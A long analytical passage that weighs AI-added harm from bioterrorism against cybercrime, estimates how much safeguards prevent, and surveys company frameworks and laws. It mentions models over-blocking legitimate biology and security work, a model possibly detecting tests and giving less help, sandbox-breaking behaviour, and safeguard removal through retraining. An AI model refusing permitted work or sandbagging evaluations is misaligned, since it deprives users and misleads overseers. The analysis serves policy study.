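For today's best models without safeguards, the rough estimate of 2,500 to 10,000 extra deaths a year comes to $22 billion to $88 billion. If cybercrime's baseline harm is $500 billion a year, AI would match the harm from those deaths by raising cybercrime 4% to 18%. A full mean might be about twice as high, which would double the increase in cybercrime needed to match it.

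### A check against the expert survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey gives another way to estimate the added deaths. The median expert's forecast of a human-caused epidemic rose by 1.2 percentage points a year if AI matched top virologists on a test. The question covered epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths but did not ask for an average toll, so the result depends on what we assume about it:

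- If every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the increase would mean 1,200 extra deaths a year, worth $10.5 billion. AI would match that by raising cybercrime by 2%.
- If the average were 2.5 million deaths, as in Righetti's model, it would mean 30,000 extra deaths a year, worth $262 billion. The break-even uplift would be 52%.

The lower figure is a lower bound, since some epidemics would kill far more than the minimum. It also leaves out lost output, which is large relative to deaths in a small epidemic and might add another $4 billion. The higher figure could also be too low, because it uses the average of 2.5 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. Excluding those that kill fewer than 100,000 would raise that average.

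Other survey results give figures above and below $262 billion. Righetti considers a rise in the chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to about 2% the closest match to his own scenario, and at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic that would cost $372 billion a year. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters added 0.4 percentage points for a large gain in novices' laboratory success, which comes to $88 billion a year. These results are broadly in line with the model's range of $105 billion to $435 billion, but they are a check only on the chance of an epidemic, because both calculations use the same death toll and price per death.

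### What would change the ranking

The comparison depends most on how much AI increases cybercrime. If the increase is only 2%, AI adds $10 billion a year in cybercrime harm on the central baseline, and the added biological harm is larger at every price per death considered so far. At $8.75 million per death, the biological harm would still be larger if ordinary graduates attempted attacks as rarely as the corrected historical comparisons suggest, which would cut the added deaths to about a fifth. If AI doubled cybercrime, the added $500 billion would exceed almost every biological estimate.

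For uplifts in between, the ranking depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a death. The table gives the break-even uplift on a $500 billion baseline.

| Value per death | 12,000 deaths (median) | 22,500 deaths (central inputs) | 49,700 deaths (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| $2.2 million | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| $3 million | 7% | 14% | 30% |
| $8.75 million | 21% | 39% | 87% |
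| $14.1 million | 34% | 63% | 140% |

If deaths are valued at current American prices, even a doubling of cybercrime would not match the mean estimate of biological harm. If the prices follow world incomes, as in the first two rows, an increase in cybercrime of 13% to 22% would be enough, which is close to the 20% that Lukosiute and colleagues consider plausible. Two people who agree on every fact about hackers and terrorists could therefore rank the harms differently because they value foreign lives and foreign money differently.

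Including victims' distress raises the estimated harm of cybercrime relative to biological catastrophe. If deaths and distress are both valued at American prices, the cyber baseline rises to nearly $1.5 trillion, and the break-even uplift in the bottom right cell falls from 140% to about 48%. The rate at which graduates attempt attacks could also reverse the ranking. If a lower rate cut the added deaths to a fifth, the mean estimate at $8.75 million per death would fall to $87 billion, which a 17% rise in cybercrime would match.

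Other choices affect the ranking only when the two harms are close. Treating stolen money as a transfer, while still ignoring distress, roughly doubles the break-even uplift. The victims' ages can change the biological figure by about a factor of two. At American prices, lost output in an epidemic adds only a few per cent to that figure. The added harm from worms is too small to affect the ranking unless the rest of the cyber uplift is also tiny.

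If we price each death at the American rate, AI that meets Righetti's thresholds and has no safeguards probably adds more expected harm through biological catastrophe than through cybercrime (perhaps a two-in-three chance). If the price follows world incomes, cybercrime has at least an even chance of being the larger added harm. For today's models, the two are too close to rank. We can be more confident that neither harm is negligible next to the other. With a 20% uplift on the central baseline, neither is more than about seven times as large as the other under any combination of price and death estimate in the table.

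## How much of each harm a safeguard would prevent

The larger harm does not automatically justify the stricter safeguard. A safeguard on the smaller harm may do more good if it stops a larger share of the misuse, or if it takes less away from legitimate users. For either field,

net benefit = added harm × share of misuse blocked × share of blocked users who find no substitute − value of legitimate use lost

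Multiplying the first three terms gives the harm prevented. Both shares should give more weight to attackers who would do more damage. A substitute is any other source of the same help, such as another company's model.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI without safeguards would add $100 billion a year to the harm in each field, which is close to Righetti's figure for biology and to a 20% uplift for cybercrime. Suppose also that classifiers stop 80% of the misuse they are designed to detect. This includes nearly all the misuse that matters in biology but only about half in cyber, because a classifier designed to detect hacking will not stop someone from writing a fraudulent message that resembles ordinary business email. Classifiers would then block 40% of cyber misuse. Finally, suppose that half of the blocked biological attackers find no substitute, compared with only a quarter of the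 blocked cybercriminals, who can often manage with weaker models.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm per year | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share of misuse blocked | 80% | 40% |
| Share of blocked users who find no substitute | 50% | 25% |
| Harm prevented per year | $40 billion | $10 billion |

The last row also shows each safeguard's break-even cost. The biological safeguard stops being worthwhile if it costs legitimate users more than $40 billion a year, and the cyber safeguard if it costs them more than $10 billion. With these shares, AI would have to add $400 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime for the cyber safeguard to prevent as much harm as the biological one.

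The shares are invented, and some other values would reverse the ranking. For example, if nine in ten blocked biological attackers could get the same help from a downloaded model, the biological safeguard would prevent only $8 billion in harm a year.

At $8.75 million per death, $40 billion is equivalent to about 4,600 deaths. The biological safeguard would do more harm than good if it slowed medical research enough to cause more than 4,600 deaths a year. For today's models, which might add $22 billion to $88 billion a year in expected harm, the limit is between 1,000 and 4,000 deaths. In cyber, much of the harm a safeguard does comes from defenders losing help. If they left enough flaws unrepaired to raise the $500 billion baseline by 2%, the added harm would cancel the safeguard's $10 billion benefit.

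Each tightening of a safeguard is justified only if it prevents more harm than the additional blocked work is worth. A positive net benefit from the safeguard as a whole therefore does not justify the strictest possible setting.

### What forecasters expect from biological safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts in its 2025 survey how much two measures would help if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The first would require the most advanced models to be closed, so users cannot download them, and protected against jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards). The second would require makers of custom DNA in major economies to screen their customers and orders.

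With both measures in place, the median forecast of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths fell from 1.25% a year to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline. The measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and $8.75 million per death, this reduction is worth $186 billion a year. If every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, it would be worth $7 billion a year. The share of AI-related harm prevented is probably somewhat lower than 89%, because screening would also stop some attackers who do not use AI.

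That result covers both measures together. If they worked independently and equally well, each would remove about 68% of the added risk on its own. Model safeguards would then prevent about $140 billion of expected harm a year without screening, but only about $45 billion if screening were already in place, because screening would have stopped most of the same attackers.

Governments have not yet fully implemented the survey's screening rule. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that American screening rules do not bind the whole private market. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* adds that screening against lists of known threats will probably miss future AI-designed ones. Both gaps make safeguards on AI models more valuable for now.

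The evidence on how much misuse those safeguards block has changed quickly. The safeguards of 2025 hardly hindered most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards refused throughout SecureBio's test. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, according to Anthropic, a newer classifier stops one known misuse technique in over 99% of cases.

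These results describe requests and techniques, but the formula uses the share of attackers stopped. Someone who can keep trying may eventually get an answer, unless the company notices and closes the account. A biological attacker probably needs many accurate answers over several months, which gives the company more chances to notice than it has with a fraudster, who may need only one convincing message.

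### What forecasters expect from safeguards against worms

In the first wave of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked about three ways to release a model that enables many moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits:

- Anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards.
- The company keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and tries to fix any general jailbreak within two weeks. These safeguards are good but imperfect, since ten testers working for two months could still find a way past them.
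- The public gets the safeguarded version for four months, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers use an unrestricted one. After that, anyone can download the model without safeguards.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that the second and third policies would make a $10 billion worm less likely than the first. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of the effect, and some expected it to be small. If a policy halved the $1 billion to $10 billion of harm a year that this capability would add, it would prevent $0.5 billion to $5 billion a year. A cyber safeguard that costs legitimate users more than that would be worthwhile only if it also prevented enough ransomware, data theft or other crime to make up the difference.

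Respondents generally expected the safeguards to work best against less skilled hackers. More capable groups might get past them, or might steal the model, remove its protections and sell exploits to others. Several also pointed out that a company can spot suspicious patterns of use but will struggle to tell attackers from security researchers.

Stopping only the less skilled hackers could prevent much of the added harm. Respondents thought these hackers were more numerous and less restrained than states, and many of the hackers could not make a worm without AI. But the researchers, experts and superforecasters disagreed about which attackers would cause most of the damage.

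Many respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be enough, because defenders have a lot of software to check and may find more flaws than they can quickly repair. Some argued that releasing the model openly afterwards would cancel the benefit, but that seems too pessimistic, since repairs made during the four months would last. Halstead and Righetti expect the extra risk from a new model to last between two weeks and three months, which a four-month head start would cover. But attackers could still use the open model to find flaws that defenders had missed.

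### When attackers can use another model

Both surveys largely assume that blocked attackers have no good substitute. The biological scenario requires the most advanced models to be closed. The second policy in the worm survey assumes that the open-weight models of 2026, which anyone can download, are no better than the best ones of August 2024. The answers are therefore better evidence of how much misuse the safeguards block than of how much harm they prevent when capable open-weight models are available.

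Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training and add knowledge that the developers left out. CSIS reports that users of Evo, an AI model for biological design, restored its knowledge of harmful viruses by training it further on data that its developers had excluded. A company can fix a jailbreak in a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

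If open-weight models are always six months behind the best closed ones, safeguards on the closed models keep attackers six months behind. The safeguards then prevent the difference between the harm the newest models would add and the harm that models from six months earlier add. Suppose that AI's added harm doubles every year and that the newest models would add $100 billion a year without safeguards. Models from six months earlier would add about $71 billion, so even perfect safeguards on the closed models would prevent only $29 billion, or 29%. If the lag were a year, they would prevent 50%, as in the worked example for biology. With a six-month lag, the safeguard in that example would prevent about $23 billion a year instead of $40 billion.

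The benefit of safeguards changes less gradually if the danger appears suddenly, such as when a model first becomes good enough to guide a science graduate through making a virus. Safeguards could then prevent most of the added harm until an open-weight model reached the same level, but very little afterwards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, considers measures outside the model especially important once capable models become widespread (*Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, 2025). Checking DNA orders and fixing software vulnerabilities can stop attackers no matter which model they used. The months gained by safeguarding closed models are more useful if governments and companies use that time to put these protections in place.

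Attackers can also fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, the older, weaker model that answers the requests Claude Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A blocked attacker or defender therefore loses only the capability that the unrestricted Mythos 5 has beyond Opus 4.8. That difference is large for writing exploits, where Mythos 5 scored far higher.

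### Why count only 6 to 12 months of harm

Halstead and Righetti argue that a company deciding when a model needs safeguards should count the expected harm over only about 6 to 12 months. Their first reason is that open-weight models appeared to be six months behind the best models, according to a January 2025 estimate. Once open-weight models match the company's model, attackers can switch to one without safeguards, so the company's safeguards prevent little further harm.

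Their second reason is that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Better methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, and the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9 each year. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 3 to 17 each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today could cost between $6 million and $31 million a year from now. Some rules apply only to models trained with a lot of computation, so a later model could match today's best without being subject to them.

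If a capability adds $100 billion of harm a year, the company should count $50 billion to $100 billion over a horizon of six months to a year. It should count legitimate users' losses from the safeguard over the same period. If harm and losses both accumulate steadily, a shorter horizon reduces them in the same proportion and does not change whether the safeguard is worthwhile. The horizon matters more for one-off costs, such as building a classifier, because a shorter one gives the company less time to recover them.

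An estimate of the harm a safeguard would prevent should not count the same substitute twice. If the estimate covers only the period before an open-weight model catches up, it should not also use a lower share of blocked users who find no substitute because of that model.

The horizon is reasonable for a company that keeps its model closed, but the six-month lag is an old estimate for models in general. Open-weight models could lag less in cyber and more in biology, or the reverse. The argument also works poorly for the developer of the first open-weight model to match the closed ones, because releasing that model would itself make other developers' safeguards less useful. If each developer assumes that someone else will soon release such a model, they may all undercount the harm.

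### How many ordinary users lose help

Anthropic has published some figures on how often its safeguards interrupt people. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, its safeguards, including those for cyber, biology and chemistry, switched users to an older model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The burden was very uneven. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports security researchers' complaints that even simple code analysis triggered the filters.

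Anthropic has since reduced these interruptions. An August update cut biology blocks by about 85%. In September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interruptions per session (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

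If these reductions compound, about 9 of every 100 biology blocks and 16 of every 100 cyber blocks would remain after the changes. Applying the reductions to the launch figure would put interruptions at fewer than 1% of sessions. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes at different times and adjusted its safeguards in between.

The November figures also indicate which restriction interrupts more work. Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall. If *x* is the cyber share of Fable 5.1's blocks and biology makes up the rest, then

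0.60*x* + 0.40(1 − *x*) = 0.55

so *x* is 0.75. After the reductions, cyber accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining blocks, or twice as many as biology. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, and it counts blocks rather than people or the value of their work. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so a biologist may lose far more than a programmer who occasionally triggers the cyber filter.

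Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, the blocks Anthropic removed had prevented almost no misuse, and removing them allowed more legitimate use without weakening protection.

Some blocked users can also switch to another model. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Switching reduces what blocked users lose, but Anthropic loses business and the users may end up with a model that has weaker protections.

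Vetted access to Mythos reduces the loss further, and some business customers can use it to scan their code without applying. One security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. For defenders who cannot get access, those missed flaws are part of the loss the safeguard causes.

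## How laws and company rules count the two kinds of harm

AI companies' rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards start by defining which harms count. That definition can determine which field gets the stricter safeguards before anyone estimates a probability.

Suppose AI adds $100 billion a year in fraud, through 50 million thefts averaging $2,000 each. Suppose it also adds 0.46 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. At $8.75 million per death, the added expected loss from the epidemic is also about $100 billion a year. A rule that adds up a year's expected losses treats the two harms as equal. A rule that covers only single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would include the epidemic, which kills 50,000 times the threshold number, but exclude the fraud, because no single theft comes close to $1 billion.

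### The wording of the rules

Companies usually define severe harm first, which determines the risks they track, and then set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), these are the most common type of threshold for cyber risks because abilities are easier to measure than risk.

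OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant AI abilities. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

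The hypothetical fraud probably does not meet two of these conditions. Its losses over a full year come to $100 billion, which is less than "hundreds of billions". Although each victim loses money immediately, the total builds up over months, which gives banks, police and AI companies time to respond.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts some cumulative harm. Its "High" threshold for cyber covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, and OpenAI lists a greater volume of existing attacks among its concerns. But the threshold concerns hacking, so a model that was only very good at deceiving people would not reach it. The framework's first version also had a threshold for persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from version 2 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reason entirely unconvincing.

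The limits are much lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The risks it covers include those that could cause more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures match California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, which also counts serious injuries. Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. They add that California penalises developers only for failing to follow their own frameworks, so two companies with quite different safeguards can both comply.

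Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, defines catastrophic risk without a figure, as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with the limits in SB 53 separately. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19.

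The policy used to list cyber operations too, but only to note that Anthropic had not settled on a threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, a rewrite that Anthropic (2026) dates to February.

Google DeepMind comes closest to using expected harm. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has a similar test for biological and cyber risks: whether a model gives attackers enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The thresholds don't quantify "severe", and the cyber threshold applies to "high impact" attacks, which probably excludes small thefts. Meta's rules fit fraud much better, because one of the thresholds the Frontier Model Forum lists for Meta is widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams.

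The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that companies must assess and reduce. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that this wording does not require a single catastrophic event, so it could cover a large increase in smaller attacks. That reading fits automated break-ins better than ordinary fraud, since a false investment offer would not ordinarily count as a sophisticated cyber-attack.

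| Rule | Harm it covers | Does $100 billion a year in small frauds count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems | Probably not |
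| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Severe expected harm from high-impact cyber attacks | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks | Unclear |
| Meta | Widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | Yes |

Whether a cybercrime reaches California's limit can depend on what counts as one incident. If a gang used an automated campaign to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, it would take $2 billion. That total is twice the limit, but if each theft counted as a separate incident, none would come close to it.

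The limits are also higher for financial losses than for deaths. At the US health department's value of $14.1 million per death, 50 deaths are equivalent to $705 million, so a purely financial loss has to be about 1.4 times as large to count in California. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 deaths and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, a financial loss has to be about seven times as large to count. The NotPetya worm, which caused roughly $10 billion in losses, would easily exceed California's limit, but the worst Lloyd's scenario for a worm, at $193 billion, would fall just short of the $200 billion assumed for OpenAI.

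### Should small losses add up?

Lukosiute and colleagues think the focus on sudden, irreversible harm may create a blind spot. Cybercrime does its damage through many separate incidents, and if AI raised that damage by a fifth, it would add $100 billion a year. They object that current rules do not clearly address whether such a total deserves the same attention as a single catastrophe, though they do not insist that it does. The Frontier Model Forum also considers it an open question how to treat help spread across many novice attackers, as opposed to help that lets one attacker cause enormous harm.

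This focus in the laws may come from company frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

There is a reasonable case for confining such rules to catastrophes. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it has other measures for smaller harms. Anthropic makes a similar argument and points to its usage policy. Also, a government cannot undo an epidemic, but people can respond to many small losses as they occur. For example, a bank that sees a new type of fraud can change its checks the following week.

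A low yearly limit would also be of little practical use. A 0.2% increase in cybercrime would add $1 billion, so almost any widely used model might exceed a limit of that size, as email and mobile phones surely would. A company could not use such a rule to tell which of its models need stronger safeguards, and existing data could not show whether a model had exceeded the limit.

Difficulty of measurement is a weak objection, though, because nobody can measure the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic either. The argument that people can respond in time is better, but it depends on how fast they respond. If AI added $100 billion a year in fraud for three years before defenders caught up, victims would lose $300 billion, more than in any of the Lloyd's scenarios. A yearly limit of around $100 billion, after subtracting what AI saves defenders, would cover harm of that size without covering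 every useful model.

But a company that took the $100 billion seriously might not prevent much of the harm by blocking more requests, because classifiers struggle to recognise fraudulent messages. It might achieve more by closing criminals' accounts and sharing evidence with banks.

### One formula for both fields

Anterola and colleagues set out to replace the companies' differing definitions with a common measure of the harm AI adds each year across all types of attack, including all the harm from small thefts.

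For cyber, they divide the $500 billion baseline among ten types of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of these would succeed:

80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The table groups their results for all ten types, assuming anyone can use the model through the company's servers.

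| Type of attack | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level attacks | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The total is a 14% increase in cybercrime, most of which does not depend on how well the model hacks. Anterola and colleagues measure hacking ability with a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same month, did so in two. The estimate would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the attack, because the researchers assume, without support from any test, that AI increases phishing and other common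 crimes by certain amounts.

They then adjust for how the company releases the model by estimating exposure, which is how much of the potential harm remains under each type of release compared with public access. Exposure depends on how many attackers can get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how heavily they can use the model, and how often they escape detection. The estimate also includes an allowance for leaks, such as theft of the model.

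| Release | Assumed exposure | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the company | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.1–9% | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Almost zero | Less than $0.01 billion |

The range for vetted users is wide because unskilled criminals rarely pass identity checks, but hackers working for a state can pose as legitimate customers. Safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year.

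Anterola and colleagues say they chose these percentages by judgement. The figures also do not account for substitutes, so restricting a model to vetted users would probably prevent less harm than the table implies.

Other choices also affect the total. The researchers apply AI's higher success rates only to the additional attempts. If existing phishers, fraudsters and ransomware gangs used the same AI and succeeded just as often, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The main estimate also leaves out defenders' gains. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if those gains cancelled half of the added harm from the most common crimes, and to about $18 billion if they cancelled all of it.

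Their division of the baseline is also doubtful. They chose the ten figures to add up to $500 billion, but the figures for the most severe attacks are implausibly high. Those figures imply about six attacks on critical infrastructure every year, at $3 billion each, and more than one national-scale attack, at $10 billion. The world would then suffer something like NotPetya, which may be the costliest cyberattack ever, every year. This error barely affects the added harm, since AI adds so little in those categories, but the more common crimes should have a larger share of the baseline.

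The researchers compare their yearly total with California's $1 billion limit, but warn that the limit applies to single incidents, so a higher yearly total does not mean it has been crossed. In their inputs, only the two largest types of attack cost more than $1 billion each on average. AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of those types a year, or one every 380 years, with expected damage of roughly $10 million a year. Because the model uses averages, some attacks of other types would also exceed $1 billion. But even if every elite and state-level attack counted, the added harm would be $0.25 billion, less than 1% of the yearly total.

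Despite this method, Anterola and colleagues recommend a cyber threshold based on a test result rather than an amount of money. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated network attack at all, using a fixed amount of computation. But they estimate that a model that always failed the test could still add $49.9 billion a year in harm through phishing and similar crimes, so their threshold would leave much of the blind spot in place.

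They illustrate the need for a common rule with the two models of April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards, whereas Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, even though its Mythos Preview was more capable. Yet Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so the lack of a threshold did not lead to a wide release. A written rule would matter more if a company were under pressure to release a dangerous model and had nothing else to stop it.

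### Why biology gets no figure

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biology but do not put numbers into it. They would measure harm in casualties, which they could compare directly with California's threshold of 50 deaths without putting a price on a life.

They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply together the chances of success at each stage. Some stages have several possible routes, which makes success more likely than the figure for any one route suggests. If three independent routes through a stage each work 10% of the time, an attacker who can try all of them gets through 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Experts disagree about how many real alternatives an attacker would have.

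The larger problem is that none of the three factors in the formula has been observed. There have been almost no sophisticated attempts, nobody has seen how often a full attack succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each factor, but they have no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

Tests of AI models do not fill the gap, because they mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already score near the top, rather than the practical stages that are more likely to stop an attacker. Anthropic's trials with experts cover more of the process. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just below the twofold increase that Anthropic had set as a warning level. Its successor, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so these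 differences may be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is being tested and give less help than it could.

Anterola and colleagues have so far only described the threshold they would like to set. Experts would give a range for how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine the ranges. AI would meet the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success enough, such as by doubling it, and if most of the increase came from the practical stages.

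The researchers' caution is understandable, but they are stricter with biology than with cyber. Their cyber baseline comes from surveys of real victims, but their estimate of the harm AI adds rests on assumed increases in attempts and success rates. They argue that cyber estimates can be corrected as data come in, but this is much less true of AI's contribution than of the baseline, since even a 20% rise in cybercrime could be invisible in the loss figures. Righetti's estimate for biology also rests on judgement, and he published it with a range wide enough to show how little anyone knows. Such a range is still more useful for comparing the two fields than no estimate, provided readers don't treat its midpoint as a measurement.

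### Strict safeguards on weak evidence

Companies adopted strong safeguards against biological misuse when the evidence was even weaker. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 blog post, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all announced within a few months that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities and that they had added protections. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" biological threshold but treated the model as though it had. Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4.

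The difference between the two fields has since narrowed. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber, and Anthropic's cyber filters now interrupt more requests than its biology filters do. But Fable 5.2 still refuses most biology research tasks. Anthropic's written thresholds also include biological weapons, while the company no longer has a policy on cyber operations.

Strict biological safeguards are not evidence that biology has the higher expected harm. Companies would have reason to adopt them even if the two expected harms were equal, because an epidemic fits their definitions of catastrophe and everyday cybercrime mostly does not. Companies also adopted them when they could not rule out that a model had a dangerous biological ability. In cyber, the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose would require safeguards only after a model has been shown to have the ability.

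Acting on weak evidence can be sensible when an estimate's range includes millions of deaths, because uncertainty raises the expected harm. But if doubt alone can keep a safeguard in place, biologists could lose access to useful help indefinitely, even if the danger turned out to be small. A company could reduce that risk by announcing what evidence would lead it to relax the safeguard, such as a large laboratory trial in which its newest model gave people with science degrees little or no advantage.

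## Should rare extreme losses count for more than their average

Suppose again that AI adds $100 billion a year of expected harm in cybercrime, through millions of small thefts, and the same amount in biology, through a higher chance of an epidemic. Many people would still put the stricter safeguards on biology. Some of their reasons are good, but the estimates already include several of them, and counting those again would exaggerate the danger.

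### Why Anthropic's chief executive puts biology first

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, concentrates on biology more than cyberattacks. His reasons are that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with AI-led cyberattacks if society invests enough. He expects less of biological defences because a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment across whole populations.

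Both are reasons to expect more harm from biology, but not to give that harm extra weight once it has been estimated. The dollar value placed on each death already accounts for the killing, and a net estimate of cyber harm already subtracts what defenders gain. If the estimates for the two fields still came out equal at $100 billion, these reasons would not justify counting the biological harm for more.

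Amodei also argues that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". That is true however rare such people are, but if they are ten times as rare as he fears, the expected harm is a tenth as large. He thinks the best objection to his view is that the unskilled attackers whom AI would help most are often disturbed people, who may lack the patience for months of work and may not want a weapon that could infect them. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that the risk adds up across millions of people over a few years.

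His evidence on uplift is less settled than his argument. According to the essay, models in mid-2025 were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear gain for novices, but it could not rule out a doubling.

By June 2026, cyber risks instead appeared to have come first. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview disrupted cybersecurity worldwide, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". Anthropic restricted access to that model even though it ranked biology as the graver danger.

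### Compensation and recovery

A bank can refund a fraud victim, and an insurer can pay a company to rebuild its network, but nobody can compensate a person who has died. The value of a statistical life already reflects much of this difference, because people who pay to reduce their risk of dying know that death is permanent.

Insurance also leaves the total loss unchanged, because other customers pay for it through their premiums, but it saves the victim from ruin. The argument therefore applies fully only to losses that someone reimburses. It applies less to a retired couple who sent their savings to a fake investment scheme and may never get the money back.

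The gap in deaths remains large even if the numbers change tenfold. If ransomware killed ten times as many older American hospital patients as the earlier rough estimate, it would kill about 160 a year. At $8.75 million per death, $100 billion of biological harm a year is equivalent to about 11,400 deaths.

An epidemic that strikes everywhere at once might also do more damage than the same number of deaths spread over a century. After a local disaster, unaffected regions can send money and doctors, but during a worldwide epidemic every country needs the same vaccines and nurses. The average of 2.5 million deaths already reflects some of this extra harm, though, because it comes from past epidemics, many of which overwhelmed the people caring for the sick. Lost output also grows more slowly than deaths, so less output is lost per death in larger epidemics.

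The worry makes most sense for an epidemic bad enough to interrupt food supplies or bring down governments. It is hard to imagine an epidemic that kills 250,000 people doing either. Even one that kills 25 million is far from certain to do so, because societies recovered from the 1918 flu.

### Recall and learning from error

Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. He therefore separates two ideas. One is that some losses are unique, such as a death, because nothing can replace what was lost. The other is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more evidence arrives.

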